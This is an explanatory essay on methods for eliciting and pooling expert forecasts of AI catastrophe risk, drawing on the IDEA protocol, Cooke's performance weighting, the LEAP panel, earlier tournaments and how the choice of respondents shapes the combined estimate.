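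The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that these numbers summarize beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies. Experts who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and each rated only the risks in their own area, where concern may be highest. Anonymity and feedback can't correct for either problem.

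Several teams studying AI-assisted cyberattacks have used a variant called IDEA, short for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describe the steps:

1. Each expert studies the same background material and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range.
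2. A facilitator collects the answers and leads a discussion of the largest disagreements.
3. Each expert privately estimates again, with no obligation to change anything.
4. The facilitator pools the second set of estimates with a formula.

Experts choose their own confidence levels, so organizers can stretch the ranges to make them comparable. Suppose an employee's best guess is 10%, and they are 50% confident that the true value is between 5% and 20%. To stretch the range to 80% confidence, organizers multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/50, or 1.6, which gives 2% to 26%.

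According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking, not to produce agreement. In that study, cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that a hypothetical AI model could solve, then estimated how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop working malware. This turns a test score into a probability of harm, which is roughly what outsiders want from AI company staff.

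The procedure takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used nine experts, and its model of a single kind of ransomware attack needed 50 sets of estimates from each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few experts know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. A platform could split the questions by expertise, asking AI company staff what a model can do and security specialists what attackers would do with it.

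### Weights from test questions

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert's estimate equal weight. A method Roger Cooke set out in 1991 gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organizer knows the answers to these questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, judging that there is a 5% chance the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

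Over 20 test questions, the truth should fall outside a calibrated expert's range about twice. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with one miss on each side and nine answers in each inner band scores 1. With three misses on each side and the rest evenly split, the score is about 0.1, and with five on each side it is about 0.0001. To get the expert's weight, the organizer multiplies the calibration score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, or sets the weight to zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

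Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies, using some test questions to set the weights and the rest to judge the results. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of them on a measure that combines calibration and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, while equal weighting was somewhat better calibrated on the questions held back. This is a reason for a platform that mainly aims for calibration not to give all the weight to a few top performers.

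The method's main advantage is speed, since an employee could answer 20 test questions in an afternoon instead of building up a record for years. The questions should again concern other companies' models. But a good score, like a good short-term track record, would be only weak evidence that an employee can judge the chance of a catastrophe.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, is the closest existing project to a standing panel of AI forecasters. Its first 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 a year for completing roughly monthly surveys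 and can win prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

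The institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. It asked for one estimate if AI progress to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and another if progress is rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans.

| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
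| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the figures were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Separate figures are more useful to legislators than a single one, because those who disagree with the panel about the speed of AI progress can choose the row that fits their own view.

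People in the industry seem to forecast AI progress much as other experts do. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on questions about AI's progress and effects, and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

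This is weak evidence about frontier company staff, though. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and with a correlation of 0.2 they would count as about four independent people. The 408 comparisons also predate the questions about catastrophe. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who took part, so they were less than half as likely as others to accept. Murphy and colleagues gave more weight to participants from underrepresented groups and found that the main results hardly changed. But weighting can't recover the views of employees who didn't take part because of what they knew.

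### How earlier forecasts scored

The best test of experts against superforecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

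The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it only weakly beat a rule that assumes nothing will change, and it didn't beat one that extends the current trend. Taking the median cancels out errors when some forecasts are too high and others too low, but most of the errors about AI progress were in the same direction.

The tournament also tested whether good short-term forecasters estimate long-term risk differently from other forecasters. They don't appear to, as the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Giving more weight to the tournament's most accurate forecasters would therefore have done little to settle how large the risk is.

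### Who gets asked

The choice of respondents can affect a combined estimate more than the formula used to combine their answers. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

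In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked a similar question of a much broader group, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median answer was 5%. In the 2022 tournament, the median for extinction alone was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Some of the gap comes from wording. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. But the summit attendees and the conference researchers answered nearly the same question, and the fivefold difference between them is probably due mostly to who was asked, since people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it.

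Invitations can therefore change a platform's figure without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the platform's other users average 10%, and it invites people like the summit attendees, who averaged 34%. The overall mean is about 12% if the invited group writes a tenth of the answers, and 22% if it writes half. A platform should decide in advance whose opinion it wants to represent, and publish each group's figure separately.

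When respondents form two distant camps, the combined estimate depends heavily on the pooling formula. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. The mean of these two figures is about 10% and the geometric mean of their odds is 1.7%, neither of which matches what either camp believes. The median of all the individual answers would depend mainly on which camp had more members.

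### What written answers can add

A forecasting panel can pool estimates better than a ranked page can, but discussion can improve the information being pooled. The reasons people give may be the most useful part of the discussion, because they show whether people are relying on the same evidence. If two employees who each estimate 20% both mention a failed test, readers can ask whether it was the same test. In the earlier example, the answer determines whether the right figure is 20% or 36%, and no formula can calculate it from the estimates alone. Where confidentiality prevents a public answer, a trusted moderator could at least check whether the evidence overlaps.

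Readers of public surveys can also catch mistakes that the designers miss, a check that private surveys of staff don't get. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after commenters on a public forum objected, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* records.

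Discussion can also produce better questions. The two camps in the adversarial collaboration looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about the risk by 2100. They didn't move much closer during the project, and they expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. Both sides can still use that question to know what to watch for. AI company staff could probably suggest better ones, since they know which test results would worry them.

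Forecasts based on public information are also becoming easier to get. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but it is still unclear how well they do on less conventional ones. If AI can already supply a good estimate from public facts, employees add most by writing down evidence that isn't public yet.
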